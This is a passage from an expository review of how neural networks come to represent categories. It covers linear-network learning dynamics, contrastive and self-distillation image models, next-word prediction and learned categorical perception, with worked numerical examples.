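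| Component | Singular value | Time with a hidden layer | Time without |
|---|---|---|---|
| What all four have in common | √7 = 2.65 | 2.1 τ | 5.6 τ |
| Animals against plants | √3 = 1.73 | 3.0 τ | 5.2 τ |
| Canary against salmon | 1 | 4.6 τ | 4.6 τ |
| Oak against rose | 1 | 4.6 τ | 4.6 τ |

The network with a hidden layer thus separates animals from plants before it separates the two animals from each other, a pattern Saxe and colleagues call progressive differentiation. Without the hidden layer, all components are at the same fraction of their final strength at any moment, apart from small differences in the last column that arise only because 0.01 is a smaller fraction of a large value than of a small one.

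The predictions for the salmon change as the components arrive:

| Learned so far | Grows | Moves | Has roots | Flies | Swims | Has bark | Has petals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common component | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Plus animals against plants | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Plus canary against salmon | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

In the first row, the network predicts the average of all items for every item. In the second row, it predicts the average of all animals for each animal. Half the animals fly, so "salmon can fly" gets a value of 0.5, even though the training data never contained a flying salmon. The value drops back to 0 only when the network distinguishes the canary from the salmon. Saxe and colleagues call this kind of temporary error an illusory correlation. The total error over all items and features falls throughout, because large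 improvements in other predictions outweigh the salmon's wrong value for flying.

The table assumes that each component is complete before the next one starts, which is true only when the starting weights are extremely small. If every component starts with a strength of 0.01, the stages overlap, and the formula gives a peak of about 0.30 for "salmon can fly". A starting strength of 0.0001 gives a peak of about 0.43. In a network with no hidden layer that starts from zero, the value stays at 0 because the contributions grow in proportion and cancel.

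Saxe and colleagues compare these errors with children's false beliefs, such as that worms have bones. They also compare the order of learning with the finding that children draw broad distinctions before fine ones. The model shows that errors of this kind can arise in a learner that sees only correct facts and corrects itself a little each time. The similar patterns are suggestive, but they don't establish that children's errors have the same origin.

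### Generalizing from one item to another

The hidden layer places item i at √a × vᵢ along each component (up to a rotation of the whole space). When the network has learned only the first two components, the canary and the salmon are at the same point, and so are the oak and the rose. This is complete abstraction in the sense used for the toy category, but it ends as the network learns what distinguishes individual items.

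As the network learns finer distinctions, it generalizes new facts more narrowly. This can be tested by teaching it that canaries have some property x, changing only the new weights from the hidden layer to x. The network's output for x on any other item is then proportional to the overlap between that item's hidden representation and the canary's. When the network has learned only the common component, the output is 1 for every item. Once it distinguishes animals from plants, the output is still 1 for the salmon but 0.21 for the oak. At the end of training, the values are 0.37 and 0.14. Saxe and colleagues connect this narrowing to studies in which older children extend a new fact to fewer things than younger children do.

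### From broad distinctions to fine ones

Four items are too few to establish a general rule, so Saxe and colleagues also analysed features passed down a family tree. Each feature starts at the root as +1 or −1 and has a small chance of changing sign along every branch, so items with a recent common ancestor tend to be more alike. They prove that the components of such data follow the branches of the tree, and that broader splits have larger singular values.

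For example, a tree with three levels of two-way splits produces eight items. If each feature has a 15% chance of changing along each branch, and there are very many features, the item similarity matrix has eigenvalues of about 1.50 for the top split, 1.01 for the middle splits and 0.51 for the splits within the last pairs. The singular values are proportional to the square roots of these numbers, so if we ignore the logarithm in the formula, the finest distinctions take about 1.7 times as long to learn as the broadest.

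Nava and Wyart (2026), in *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence*, found a similar pattern in text. They used WordNet, a database that places specific terms under more general ones, and observed that words close together in its hierarchy tend to appear near each other more often in text. For idealized trees, they prove that if co-occurrence falls steadily with distance in the tree, the leading component does not separate the branches, and the next components separate them from the broadest divisions to the finest. In word2vec, a simple method that represents each word based on the words that appear near it, the second component for a small set of organism words separated plants from animals. The next two separated birds from fish and flowers from trees.

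They repeated the test on many small trees from WordNet, up to 5,000 for each starting word. The leading components matched the prediction much better than when the researchers shuffled the words. The match extended to the vectors that Gemma 2B, a language model from Google, uses to score each possible next word. These results concern the strength of components in finished representations, and the theory does not cover the training of a language model. The tests also left out ambiguous words. Text is a special case of learning without labels, because category names such as "bird" and "animal" are among the words.

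### Typical members and prototypes

Rosch and Mervis described categories whose members share overlapping sets of features. People treat some members as more typical than others. For example, they consider a sparrow a more typical bird than a penguin. One could explain this by counting the features that an item shares with its category, but that requires knowing which features matter, which in turn requires knowing the category's members.

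The singular value decomposition determines both together. With the item–feature table as Σyx, as above, each component satisfies

vᵢ = (1/s) × sum over features of (uₘ × value of feature m for item i)

uₘ = (1/s) × sum over items of (vᵢ × value of feature m for item i)

Saxe and colleagues interpret vᵢ as the typicality of item i and the list u as the category's prototype. An item is typical if it has the features that weigh heavily in the prototype, and a feature weighs heavily if typical items have it.

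Suppose there are only three birds, a sparrow, a robin and a penguin, and two features. All the birds have feathers, but only the sparrow and the robin fly. Counting the birds equally gives feathers a weight of 3 and flying a weight of 2. A bird's score is the sum of its features' weights, so the sparrow and the robin each score 5 and the penguin scores 3, or 0.6 of the sparrow's score. If the penguin then counts as only 0.6 of a bird, the weight of feathers falls to 2.6 while flying stays at 2, and the penguin's score becomes 2.6/4.6 = 0.57 of the sparrow's. With further rounds, this ratio settles at 0.56. Gradient descent does something similar when it adjusts both layers at once.

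More typical items produce larger responses along the component, so any measure of performance that increases with the response will be higher for typical items. People also verify more quickly that typical items belong to a category. This agreement between the model and human behaviour is qualitative, because an item's typicality in the model depends entirely on which features somebody lists.

### How coherent must a category be?

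Real categories are hidden among many items and features that have nothing to do with them. Suppose there are N_o items and N_f features, of which K_o items and K_f features belong to a category. A feature of the category occurs in its members with probability p, and everywhere else features occur with a lower probability q. Saxe and colleagues define the category's coherence as

C = SNR × K_o K_f / √(N_o N_f), where SNR = (p − q)² / (q(1 − q))

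(This C is a single number, unlike the covariance matrix above.) For large datasets, they show that the learned component has no overlap with the category if C is 1 or less, and that the overlap grows with C above 1.

With 1,000 items and 1,600 features, √(N_o N_f) is about 1,265. If background features occur in 10% of cases and category features occur in 40% of members, the SNR is 1. A category with 40 items and 40 features then has a coherence of 1,600/1,265 = 1.26, which is above the threshold. A category with 30 items and 30 features has a coherence of 0.71, which is too low for it to be detectable in the leading component.

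With 40 items and features, the formula from Saxe and colleagues gives a squared overlap of only about 0.19 between the learned and true lists of category features (1 would be perfect), even though they write that the network can easily learn the category. If the features occurred in 70% of members instead of 40%, the SNR would be 4 and the squared overlap about 0.77. Crossing the threshold makes the category detectable, but recovering it accurately requires a good deal more coherence.

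The network can still learn to predict the training items correctly when a category is below the threshold. Each item has its own input unit, so the network can eventually store all of that item's features, including the noise.

PCA on the toy category has a similar threshold. According to random matrix theory, with N features and n items, a block of k covariant features stands out from the noise only if k is greater than about 1 + √(N/n). With 10 features and 1,500 items, this threshold is 1.08, so two covariant features are enough. With 10,000 features and the same number of items, it is 3.6, so the category needs at least four. Under nearly the same conditions, the labelled unit in the earlier calculation sorted about 78% of new items correctly after one step, with only two covariant features. Labels can therefore make a category learnable when the correlations are too weak to reveal it.

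### Which categories come out

The strongest distinction need not be the broadest. People are quickest to name things at an intermediate level, such as "bird" rather than "animal" or "robin", while the family-tree model always favours the broadest split. Saxe and colleagues point out that naming tasks usually involve older children and adults, so the two findings need not conflict. They also give a formula for the strength of a split in a regular hierarchy. The square of the split's singular value equals the sum of any item's similarities to the members of its own category (itself included) minus the sum of its similarities to the members of one sibling category.

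Suppose an item has a similarity of 1 to itself, −0.5 to its nearest relative, and 0.1 to each of two items in the other branch. The broad split then has a strength of (1 − 0.5) − (0.1 + 0.1) = 0.3, and the fine split has a strength of 1 − (−0.5) = 1.5. The network learns the fine split first because close relatives have opposite features. Only data on real animals can show whether they have such features at the level of "bird" and "fish".

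Adding a single feature can also change the groups. Saxe and colleagues add to the canary table a feature that only the canary and the rose have, perhaps bright colour. The split between animals and plants remains, with the same singular value of 1.73. But although the salmon's features haven't changed, the next component, with a singular value of 1.36, now groups it with the oak and separates them from the canary and the rose. The last component groups the salmon with the rose and separates them from the canary and the oak.

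This change is smaller than it looks, because the extra feature mostly breaks a tie. In the original table, the canary–salmon and oak–rose components both had a singular value of 1, so any mixture of the two described the data equally well, including mixtures close to the ones that appear after the change. But ties like this occur at every level of a perfectly regular tree, and in those cases it would be a mistake to interpret any one component as the category the network has learned.

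Not every component corresponds to a category. For items arranged in a ring, Saxe and colleagues find that the components are waves of different frequencies, and the items spread smoothly along each wave without forming groups. In the toy category, the first component has only two values, √2 and −√2, and the gap between them makes it a category. The variance alone can't show this, because values spread evenly over a suitable range would have the same variance.

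### How far the results extend

The exact solutions depend on linear units, small starting weights and inputs that do not overlap. A linear network cannot construct a feature that indicates whether two other features match. It also cannot classify a new item in the canary example, because the item would have no input unit and the existing inputs carry no information about appearance. Photographs of different birds, however, do overlap. *Make Haste Slowly* (2025) relaxes the no-overlap assumption somewhat, requiring only that the input correlations and the input–output correlations share a set of singular vectors, and uses linear networks as building blocks for a theory of ReLU networks.

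The size of the starting weights affects the representations as well as the timing. Saxe and colleagues trained networks with 32 hidden units on the canary data. Two networks that started with different small weights developed very different hidden units, but the similarities between items were nearly identical in both. With large starting weights, the similarities differed too, although the networks gave the same outputs. Inferring categories from the similarities in a hidden layer is therefore more reliable for networks that started with small weights.

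For nonlinear networks, most of the support comes from simulations. *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning* (2013), which introduced the solutions, found that they reasonably approximate training in deep nonlinear networks. Saxe and colleagues show that their linear network develops in much the same way as an older nonlinear model of animals and plants, separating the two kingdoms first, then birds from fish and trees from flowers. *Neural networks* (2023), a review, calls the agreement with that line of modelling qualitative. *Meta-learners' learning dynamics are unlike learners'* (2019) reports that deep nonlinear networks have also been found empirically to learn strong components before weak ones, but it studies an exception, networks that have first learned how to learn a type of problem.

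*How are linear representations learned?* (2026) solves for the degree of abstraction in the hidden layers during training with two concepts. Compared with earlier theory, it allows more varied relations between inputs and targets and tracks abstraction more closely, from layer to layer and through the nonlinear activation functions.

*Geometry of Semantics in Next-Token Prediction* (2025) applies a related analysis to models that predict the next word. It treats concepts as components of a matrix that records which words can follow which contexts. In a small example with a squared-error loss, reweighting the loss made the network learn all the components at the same time. Whether a network learns broad categories first therefore depends on the training objective, even when the data and architecture stay the same.

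## Why do large models trained without labels group things by category?

The networks in the previous section learn whatever varies together most strongly, which in photographs can easily be the lighting rather than the kind of object. Large image models trained without labels still tend to place photographs of dogs near each other. Many of these models have a different training target, which is to represent altered versions of the same photograph alike.

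### Contrastive training, step by step

SimCLR, a widely used method of contrastive learning, takes a batch of photographs, say 1,024, and makes two views of each. To make a view, it crops the photograph at random and may also mirror, recolour, turn grey or blur the crop. The network then converts each view into a representation.

The loss depends on the cosine similarity between representations, which is 1 if they point in the same direction, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they point in opposite directions. For a view z whose partner is z⁺, one common form of the loss is

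−sim(z, z⁺) + log(sum over other photographs of e^sim(z, z′))

where z′ is a view of another photograph. The first term pulls the two views of one photograph together. The second pushes other photographs away, and pushes hardest on those that are already close. A photograph with a similarity of 0.9 gets about four times the push of one with a similarity of −0.5, because e^0.9 is about four times e^−0.5.

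If the network gave every photograph the same representation, all similarities would be 1 and the loss would be log(1,023) = 6.93. If the two views of each photograph had the same representation and the representations of different photographs were at right angles, the loss would be 5.93. It can't go much lower, because the average similarity among many photographs can't be far below zero. Training can therefore lower the loss by at most about 1 from that of a network that represents every photograph identically.

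Nothing in this training method refers to categories. The loss even pushes apart the representations of two dog photographs, and *SiamMM* (Wang, Huang and Liang, 2024) argues that this repulsion between similar images hampers learning.

### How much do same-class comparisons matter?

Luthra, Yang and Galanti (2025), in *Self-Supervised Contrastive Learning is Approximately Supervised Contrastive Learning*, prove that the repulsion between members of a class adds little to the contrastive loss when there are many classes. They compare this loss with a version that uses labels to avoid pushing apart photographs of the same class, such as two photographs of dogs. They also prove that the ideal solution for the labelled version is neural collapse, in which all members of a class are represented by a single point.

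The proof is short. Similarities lie between −1 and 1, so every term in the sum lies between e^−1 and e. In the worst case, each same-class term is e² times as large as each of the others. But with C classes of equal size, there are C − 1 times as many photographs in the other classes, so the same-class terms can multiply the sum by at most 1 + e²/(C − 1). Taking logarithms gives

loss with labels ≤ contrastive loss ≤ loss with labels + log(1 + e²/(C − 1))

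| Number of classes | Largest possible gap |
|---|---|
| 2 | 2.13 |
| 10 | 0.60 |
| 100 | 0.072 |
| 1,000 | 0.0074 |

With two classes, the bound is useless because it exceeds the total possible gain from training, which is about 1. With 100 classes it is about 7% of that total, and with 1,000 it is under 1%. Many implementations divide the similarities by a small constant, the temperature, which loosens the bound. With a temperature of 0.5, e² becomes e⁴ and the bound for 100 classes rises from about 0.07 to 0.44, while the possible gain from training only doubles.

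Luthra, Yang and Galanti trained networks with both losses. They then trained a linear probe, which is a single layer of weights, on top of the finished representation, using 100 labelled examples per class. The table shows the probe's accuracy on new photographs.

| Training loss | CIFAR-10 (10 classes) | CIFAR-100 (100 classes) | mini-ImageNet (100 classes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contrastive, without labels | 86.3% | 61.7% | 72.9% |
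| Same-class comparisons left out | 95.6% | 73.7% | 81.3% |

The measured gap between the two losses shrank as the number of classes grew, as the theorem requires. The gap in accuracy did not shrink consistently. It was 9.3 points on a dataset with 10 classes, and 12.0 and 8.4 points on two datasets with 100. Luthra, Yang and Galanti acknowledge that two losses can be close in value while the networks that minimize them have different representations. The accuracy results fit this limitation, although the comparison is rough because the datasets differ.

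Contrastive training only modestly reduced the total spread within classes relative to the distance between them, but it reduced the relative spread along the line joining two class centres by about a factor of ten. The representations of different dog photographs therefore remained far apart, but mostly in directions that don't make dogs harder to tell from cars.

### The same bound for random classes

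Suppose we shuffle the labels of mini-ImageNet, so that each "class" contains a random mixture of dogs, ships and bottles. The class sizes haven't changed, so the bound is still 0.072. Luthra, Yang and Galanti point out that the bound holds for every labelling at once, so the theorem can't explain why the network groups dogs with dogs.

The loss is almost the same for real and random groups. If a network puts all the photographs of each of 100 classes at one point and spreads the 100 points out evenly, each photograph has a similarity of 1 with about 1% of the others and −1/99 with the rest. The average of e^sim is then about 1.007, compared with about 1 for the best possible arrangement, so the loss is only 0.007 above its minimum. The loss would be exactly the same if the photographs in each of the 100 groups were chosen at random.

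*The Trade-off between Universality and Label Efficiency of Representations from Contrastive Learning* (2023) gives a simple example in which a linear classifier on any optimal representation is wrong half the time on average when labels are assigned at random. Linear classifiers predict real categories far more accurately, so something other than the value of the loss must favour those categories. Possible causes are the alterations made to the training inputs, the architecture and the data.

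### What the alterations preserve

Altering the colours but not the shapes trains the network to treat colour as irrelevant. *Which Tasks Survive Self-Supervised Learning?* (Luthra, Bryant and colleagues, 2026) makes this precise for an idealized training objective. Training makes the network's r outputs agree as closely as possible between two views of the same item, while requiring the outputs to be uncorrelated and have equal variance. The paper proves that the best solution keeps the r most stable functions of the input, meaning those whose value in one view best predicts their value in another.

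To see how this works, suppose items like those in the toy category have features that vary independently, and each alteration randomly flips some of them. If a feature flips with probability q, its correlation between two views is (1 − 2q)². The product of two features indicates whether they match, and its correlation between views is the product of the two features' correlations.

| Function of the item | Chance of a flip | Correlation between views |
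|---|---|---|
| Feature 1 | 5% | 0.81 |
| Feature 2 | 10% | 0.64 |
| Whether features 1 and 2 match | | 0.52 |
| Feature 3 | 30% | 0.16 |
| Any other feature | 50% | 0 |

A network with three outputs keeps the first three rows and drops feature 3. A probe can then read the category perfectly if feature 1 defines it, but not at all if feature 3 does. PCA could not have found either category, because no two features are correlated. Here the choice of alterations partly replaces the labels used in supervised learning, and it rules out some categories before training begins.

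The theory also fits the measured spread within classes. Because the outputs must keep their variance, members of a category that can be read out perfectly still differ from one another in every direction except the one that separates them from non-members.

Luthra, Bryant and colleagues tested the theory on CelebA, a set of 202,599 photographs of faces with 40 yes-or-no attributes. They scored each attribute from 0 to 1 by how much of it the representation preserved. The best-preserved attributes scored close to 1, but the average over all 40 was clearly lower. For networks trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, scores reconstructed from the most stable directions had a median error below 0.05. The test provides limited evidence about how networks learn, because the researchers looked for stable directions in the representations of networks that had already been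 trained.

### Why the architecture matters

Labels that have nothing to do with category can also be stable across views. If a view still shows which photograph it came from, a label assigned at random to each photograph is as stable as "dog". Saunshi, Ash and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Contrastive Learning Requires Incorporating Inductive Biases*, found that photographs remain identifiable after ordinary alterations. They trained a network on the 5,000 training photographs of a single CIFAR-10 class to identify which photograph an altered view came from. It was right more than 99.5% of the time on new views.

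Earlier theories assumed that altered versions of different dog photographs overlap, so that a chain of similar images connects all the dogs. These results make that hard to believe for CIFAR-10, where contrastive learning works even though altered versions of different photographs seem to be almost entirely distinct.

Saunshi and colleagues show how learning can fail on a task much like the toy category, in which only the first k features determine the label. An alteration multiplies all the other features by a random number between 0 and 1. This never changes a feature's sign, so a sufficiently flexible network can identify each item and place it anywhere. Shuffling the items in a good representation among the available positions then mixes the two categories completely without changing the loss.

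| Representation | Contrastive loss | Accuracy of a linear readout |
|---|---|---|
| Constructed to keep the category | 4.939 | 100% |
| Constructed to scramble the category | 4.939 | 50% |
| Trained two-layer network | 5.039 | 74.1% |
| The same with weight decay | 5.040 | 89.5% |
| Trained linear network | 5.134 | 99.5% |

The linear network has the worst loss of the five but nearly the best accuracy. It is not flexible enough to memorize individual items, so it can make two views agree only by giving little weight to the features that the alteration shrinks. The two-layer networks differ by 0.001 in loss but by 15 points in accuracy, which shows that the details of training also matter.

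Saunshi and colleagues added a few pseudorandom pixels to each CIFAR-10 photograph, which barely changed how it looked to a person. The alterations used in training left these pixels in place. Two architectures, a vision transformer and an MLP-Mixer, reached a very low contrastive loss by using the added pixels, but their representations were then hardly better than guessing for the real classes. A convolutional ResNet did not use the added pixels and did well on the real classes despite a much higher loss. With the full set of standard alterations and no added pixels, the three architectures behaved very similarly. Removing cropping and mirroring increased the differences between them, so strong alterations seem to make the choice of architecture less important.

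The effect also appears in text. On news articles sorted into four topics, a simple model that ignores word order reached about 90% accuracy with every alteration tested, while a transformer could reach a low loss without learning a correspondingly good representation.

In *A Theoretical Study of Inductive Biases in Contrastive Learning*, HaoChen and Ma (2022) prove a more general result, that networks of limited capacity recover groupings that suit their architecture and ignore many others also present in the data. This partly explains why random groups don't appear. Convolutional networks respond to patterns of edges and textures wherever they occur, and photographs of dogs share such patterns, unlike photographs chosen at random. But it is hard to measure in advance how well a grouping suits a large network's architecture, and at present researchers mostly find out by training the network.

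### Learning from a slower copy of the network

The DINO family of image models uses self-distillation instead of explicitly pushing photographs apart. One network, the student, learns to reproduce the outputs of another, the teacher, whose weights are a running average of the student's earlier weights. Each network takes a view of a photograph and outputs a probability for each of a large set of clusters. The student's view differs from the teacher's and is often a small crop, but the student is trained to match the teacher's probabilities.

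Both networks could agree perfectly by putting everything into one cluster. Kittler, Atito and Awais (2026), in *Information theoretic underpinning of self-supervised learning by clustering*, derive a remedy from the requirement that clusters be about equally full. Their method divides the teacher's probability for each cluster by the share of all items in that cluster, then rescales the results to add up to 1. Suppose one cluster holds 90% of the items and another 10%, and a photograph has probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2 for them. Division gives 0.89 and 2, which become 0.31 and 0.69 after rescaling, so the photograph now counts mainly towards the small cluster. Kittler and colleagues show that simplifying this step leads to centering, the method used in the original DINO.

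Siméoni, Vo and colleagues (2025) scaled the approach up to 6.7 billion weights in *DINOv3*. Their model is also trained to predict the representations of hidden patches of a photograph, and a further term in the loss spreads the representations out. It uses about 256,000 clusters for whole images, far more than there are categories in any of the usual tests, so the clusters can hardly correspond one-to-one to everyday categories. *UltraBench 2* (2026), a comparison of image models on ultrasound pictures, still included DINOv3 as a strong general-purpose baseline.

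Good category information about a whole image doesn't guarantee good information about its parts. During long training runs, DINOv3 kept getting better at classifying whole photographs but became worse at marking out the objects in them. After about 200,000 steps, its representations of unrelated image patches began to resemble each other. Siméoni and colleagues corrected this with "Gram anchoring", which keeps the similarities between patches close to those in an earlier version of the network.

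### What the choice of photographs contributes

The photographs used to train DINOv3 had no category labels, but people and algorithms selected them with some care. From about 17 billion Instagram photographs, one procedure chose 1.689 billion to cover visual concepts evenly. Another selected photographs similar to those in existing research datasets. The researchers also added several of these datasets directly, and 10% of the training batches contained only photographs from ImageNet, whose makers had collected them category by category.

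A comparison of shorter training runs gives an idea of how much this matters:

| Training data | ImageNet, linear probe | ImageNet, nearest neighbours | iNaturalist 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unselected photographs | 84.8% | 80.1% | 70.1% |
| Full selection | 87.2% | 84.6% | 87.0% |

Selecting the training photographs added only 2.4 points to the linear probe's score on ImageNet, so most of that result doesn't depend on selection. It added 17 points on iNaturalist, where the task is to identify plant and animal species. Selection seems to matter more for distinctions that are rare in the data. Even the unselected photographs are not a random sample of the visible world, though, because people usually photograph things they can name.

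### Linear readout and clustering

The linear-probe figures come from classifiers trained with ImageNet's labels. They show that some combination of the network's outputs separates the classes, but the labels determine which combination. The nearest-neighbour test is stricter because it trains no new weights. It gives each photograph the label of the most similar labelled photographs.

After its full training run, DINOv3 scored 0.7 to 0.9 points below the best models trained on captioned images on ImageNet linear probes. The difference nearly disappeared on two cleaner versions of the test. *CanViT* (2026) independently checked the smaller DINOv3 models, and its linear probes matched or exceeded the best accuracy that Siméoni and colleagues had reported on one of the cleaner versions.

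Clustering is a harder test of whether categories stand out without labels. In *Unsupervised Image Classification with Adaptive Nearest Neighbor Selection and Cluster Ensembles*, Baydar and Akbas (2025) started from the fixed representations of DINOv2, the previous model in the family. They trained 50 small classifiers to assign each photograph to the same cluster as its close neighbours, combined the 50 outputs, and trained a final classifier on the result. This classifier reached 70.4% accuracy on ImageNet, and they believe theirs is the first fully unsupervised method to exceed 70%. The number of classes still had to be given in advance.

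The difference between 87.2% and 70.4% doesn't measure exactly how much labels help, because the two figures come from different models. But part of the difference probably comes from the task itself. *SiamMM* notes that over 10% of ImageNet's classes are breeds of dog, and nothing in the photographs indicates that dogs should be divided so finely. *SCAN* (2020), an earlier clustering method, points out that a human annotator without prior knowledge would also find it hard to sort the photographs into ImageNet's classes.

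Clustering matches the labels much better when there are fewer classes. *Unsupervised Semantic Segmentation with Self-supervised Object-centric Representations* (2022) clustered representations from the original DINO for random subsets of ImageNet. Accuracy was 91.3% for 50 classes and 83.1% for 200. Representations from a network trained with labels gave 91.2% and 82.2%, so in this test DINO's groups matched the labels at least as well as the supervised network's. However, the supervised network was an older ResNet-50, so the difference in architecture may account for some of the result.

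### A child's view

Video from a camera on a child's head is much less tidy than the photographs in these datasets, most of which people took deliberately. *Self-supervised learning through the eyes of a child* (2020) describes networks trained on unlabelled head-camera video from three children. A linear readout from these networks could tell apart everyday categories found in the children's surroundings with high accuracy, and needed only a handful of examples to generalize to new members of a category.

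Orhan and Lake continued this work in *Learning high-level visual representations from a child's perspective without strong inductive biases* (2023). They trained networks on the combined recordings, which amount to about 40 days of waking experience. The networks learned to group objects by kind and did reasonably well at segmenting objects in images. Some psychologists have proposed that children need a built-in ability to segment objects, or a built-in tendency to generalize by kind. These results suggest that such strong biases may be unnecessary.

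These results don't show that children learn the same way. Orhan and Lake note that a brain may be unable to use the learning methods of deep networks, in which case the results overestimate what a child could learn from the same experience. They could also be an underestimate, because children can move around and pick things up, while the network only watches. Because the readout uses labels, high accuracy doesn't show that the categories would stand out as separate groups.

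### Predicting what is missing

Networks can also learn by predicting a hidden part of the input. For images, the simplest target is the missing pixels. Predicting them rewards a network for representing light and texture, much as training an ordinary autoencoder does. Reviewing earlier work, Siméoni and colleagues note that predicting a learned representation of the hidden part leads to higher-level representations than predicting pixels.

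In text, the hidden part is a word, and words of the same kind tend to have the same neighbours. Suppose a tiny language has only these continuations:

| Current word | "sleeps" | "moves" | "breaks" |
|---|---|---|---|
| dog | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| cat | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| glass | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| plate | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The table has the same form as the one with the canary and the salmon, with words in place of items and next words in place of features. If the four words are equally common and a network treats them all alike, the best probabilities it can assign to the next words are 0.25, 0.5 and 0.25, and its average loss is 1.04. Distinguishing animals from breakable objects reduces the loss to 0.69. Distinguishing "dog" from "cat" reduces it no further, so minimizing the loss doesn't require the network to represent them differently. In real text, "dog" and "cat" are followed by somewhat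 different words, and a network that learns these differences will separate the two later in training.

Jeffrey Elman showed in *Finding Structure in Time* (1990) that a network can learn to group words by category while being trained only to predict the next word. He trained a small recurrent network, which receives its own previous hidden activations along with each new word, on 10,000 simple sentences. The vocabulary had 29 words, and the input codes contained no information about which words were alike. Elman then averaged each word's hidden activations over all its contexts and clustered the averages. Nouns separated from verbs, and within the nouns, animate things separated from inanimate ones. When he replaced "man" with the unfamiliar word "zog", without further training, "zog" clustered with the other words much as "man" had.

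Elman had generated the sentences from templates with slots for classes such as humans, animals and food, so the network recovered categories that he had put into the data, though it wasn't given their names. Nava and Wyart's results are stronger evidence that ordinary text contains such categories, because lexicographers had compiled WordNet for other purposes. But learning to predict words doesn't train a network to distinguish two kinds of thing that appear in exactly the same sentences, however different they look.

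## What does learning with labels change in the distances between items?

We can calculate the average distances between items in the toy category before any network has processed them. If two items differ on a feature, one has the value +1 and the other −1, which adds 2² = 4 to their squared distance. An irrelevant feature differs in half of all pairs, so it adds 2 on average. A covariant feature adds nothing within a category and 4 between categories. With N features, k of them covariant, the average squared distances are

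within a category: 2(N − k)

between categories: 4k + 2(N − k)

Suppose training with labels removes all weight from the irrelevant features and leaves each covariant feature with a weight of 1. The squared distances then become 0 within a category and 4k between categories. For N = 10, this gives:

| k | Within, before | Between, before | Within, after | Between, after | Weight growth needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
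| 8 | 4 | 36 | 0 | 32 | 1.06 |
| 5 | 10 | 30 | 0 | 20 | 1.22 |
| 2 | 16 | 24 | 0 | 8 | 1.73 |
| 1 | 18 | 22 | 0 | 4 | 2.35 |

Ignoring the irrelevant features brings the members of each category closer together, but it also brings the two categories closer to each other, because those features contributed to the distance between them too. The last column gives the factor by which the covariant weights must grow to keep the categories as far apart as they were. These weights keep growing in the logistic unit described earlier, so whether labels increase the absolute distance between the categories depends on how long training lasts and how high the units' activation functions let activations rise.

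### Categorical perception

Psychologists use the term categorical perception for a similar change in how alike things look. In the standard example, two shades from either side of the boundary between green and blue look more different than two greens, even if the difference in wavelength is the same. Pérez-Gay and colleagues attribute the colour effect to evolved colour detectors rather than to language, because speakers of languages with a single word for green and blue show it too.

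Learning can produce similar effects. Members of a category are usually more similar to each other than to non-members even before learning, as in every row of the table, so researchers measure similarity before and after someone learns the category. They look for separation (larger distances between categories) and compression (smaller distances within them).

### Networks that sort lines by length

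*Categorical Perception and the Evolution of Supervised Learning in Neural Nets* (Harnad, Hanson and Lubin, 1991) made this comparison in small networks. The items were eight lines of different lengths. A network first learned to reproduce each line at its output, which gave baseline distances between the lines' hidden representations. It then had to label the four shorter lines "short" and the four longer ones "long" while still reproducing each line.

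The lines were coded in six ways. In the simplest "place" code, line 4 is 00010000, and all lines are equally far apart. In the simplest "thermometer" code, line 4 is 11110000, so lines of similar length have similar codes. The other four codes blurred these two or sharpened the contrast between neighbouring inputs.

After training with labels, compression and separation appeared with all six codes. The effect persisted with twelve hidden units, so it does not depend on squeezing the eight inputs through a smaller layer. It was present but smaller in networks whose training stopped as soon as they could separate the two categories. With further training, the distances changed more than the task seemed to require.

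In one check, which compared networks that had only reproduced the lines with separate networks that had learned both tasks, the effect was much smaller and did not appear with every code. So part of the effect seems to depend on starting from weights that already reproduce the items.

Harnad and colleagues explain the effect by what happens in each phase of training. While a network learns to reproduce the lines, their representations spread out as far as the activation limits of 0 and 1 allow. With the place code and three hidden units, they move into the corners of a cube. To learn the labels, the network then has to get four of them on each side of a plane, so some have to move. The push from the labels is strongest on items near the plane and falls off roughly exponentially with distance. The logistic unit from earlier behaves similarly. Its error is 0.5 for an item exactly on the boundary,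 0.12 for a correctly sorted item whose total is 2 away from it, and 0.018 at a distance of 4.

Two categories on a line are a special case, since each contains one end of the range. Harnad, Hanson and Lubin (1995), in *Learned Categorical Perception in Neural Nets*, therefore repeated the experiment with twelve lines and three categories, and got much the same result with all six codes. They also trained some networks with labels for only the shortest and longest line in each category. The network sorted the unlabelled lines correctly with a blurred thermometer code but not with the simple place code, which makes sense because the place code contains no information about which lines are neighbours.

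### Exposure first, labels second

Thériault and colleagues applied this two-phase design to the toy category. They first trained an autoencoder to represent getting to know things by looking at them. They then used its weights as the starting weights of a network that learns the labels. Separation and compression are the changes in average distance from the end of the first phase to the end of the second.

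The first phase resembles PCA. The second resembles linear discriminant analysis (LDA), which uses the labels to find the direction with the largest value of

S = (difference between the two category averages)² / (variance within A + variance within B)

PCA and LDA can disagree, as they do in the earlier example with four features that each agree with the category in 90% of items and three that follow the light. PCA ranks the light first by a narrow margin. LDA ranks the category first by a wide margin. The two categories have the same average brightness, so S is 0 for the light. Along the category direction, the averages are 1.6 and −1.6 and the variance within each category is 0.36, so S = 3.2²/0.72 = 14.2. The analogy with networks is loose, since a network trained with labels reduces its classification error and doesn't maximize S directly.

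In the simulation that matches the toy category, Thériault and colleagues used 1,500 items and tried N = 10, 20, 50 and 100. They did five runs, each with new categories and new starting weights. Labels barely changed the distances when k was large. As k fell, separation and compression generally increased.

The variance along the category direction grows with k, so when k is large, nearly all of the separation between categories happens in the first phase, before the network learns the labels. Thériault and colleagues compare this to someone who has looked at hundreds of pictures of cats and cars and only needs to learn which name goes with which. When k is small, irrelevant features account for most of the variation that the autoencoder has learned to preserve, so the labels have more to change.

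Near k = 1, compression became even stronger, but separation weakened, although it didn't disappear. Thériault and colleagues attribute this to the loss of dimensions, since distances shrink when fewer features contribute to them. The table at the start of this section shows the same effect at k = 1, where a single feature has to keep the categories apart and its weight must more than double to make up for the nine that no longer count. So the weaker separation is partly a result of measuring absolute distances, and it doesn't mean that the categories have become harder to tell apart.

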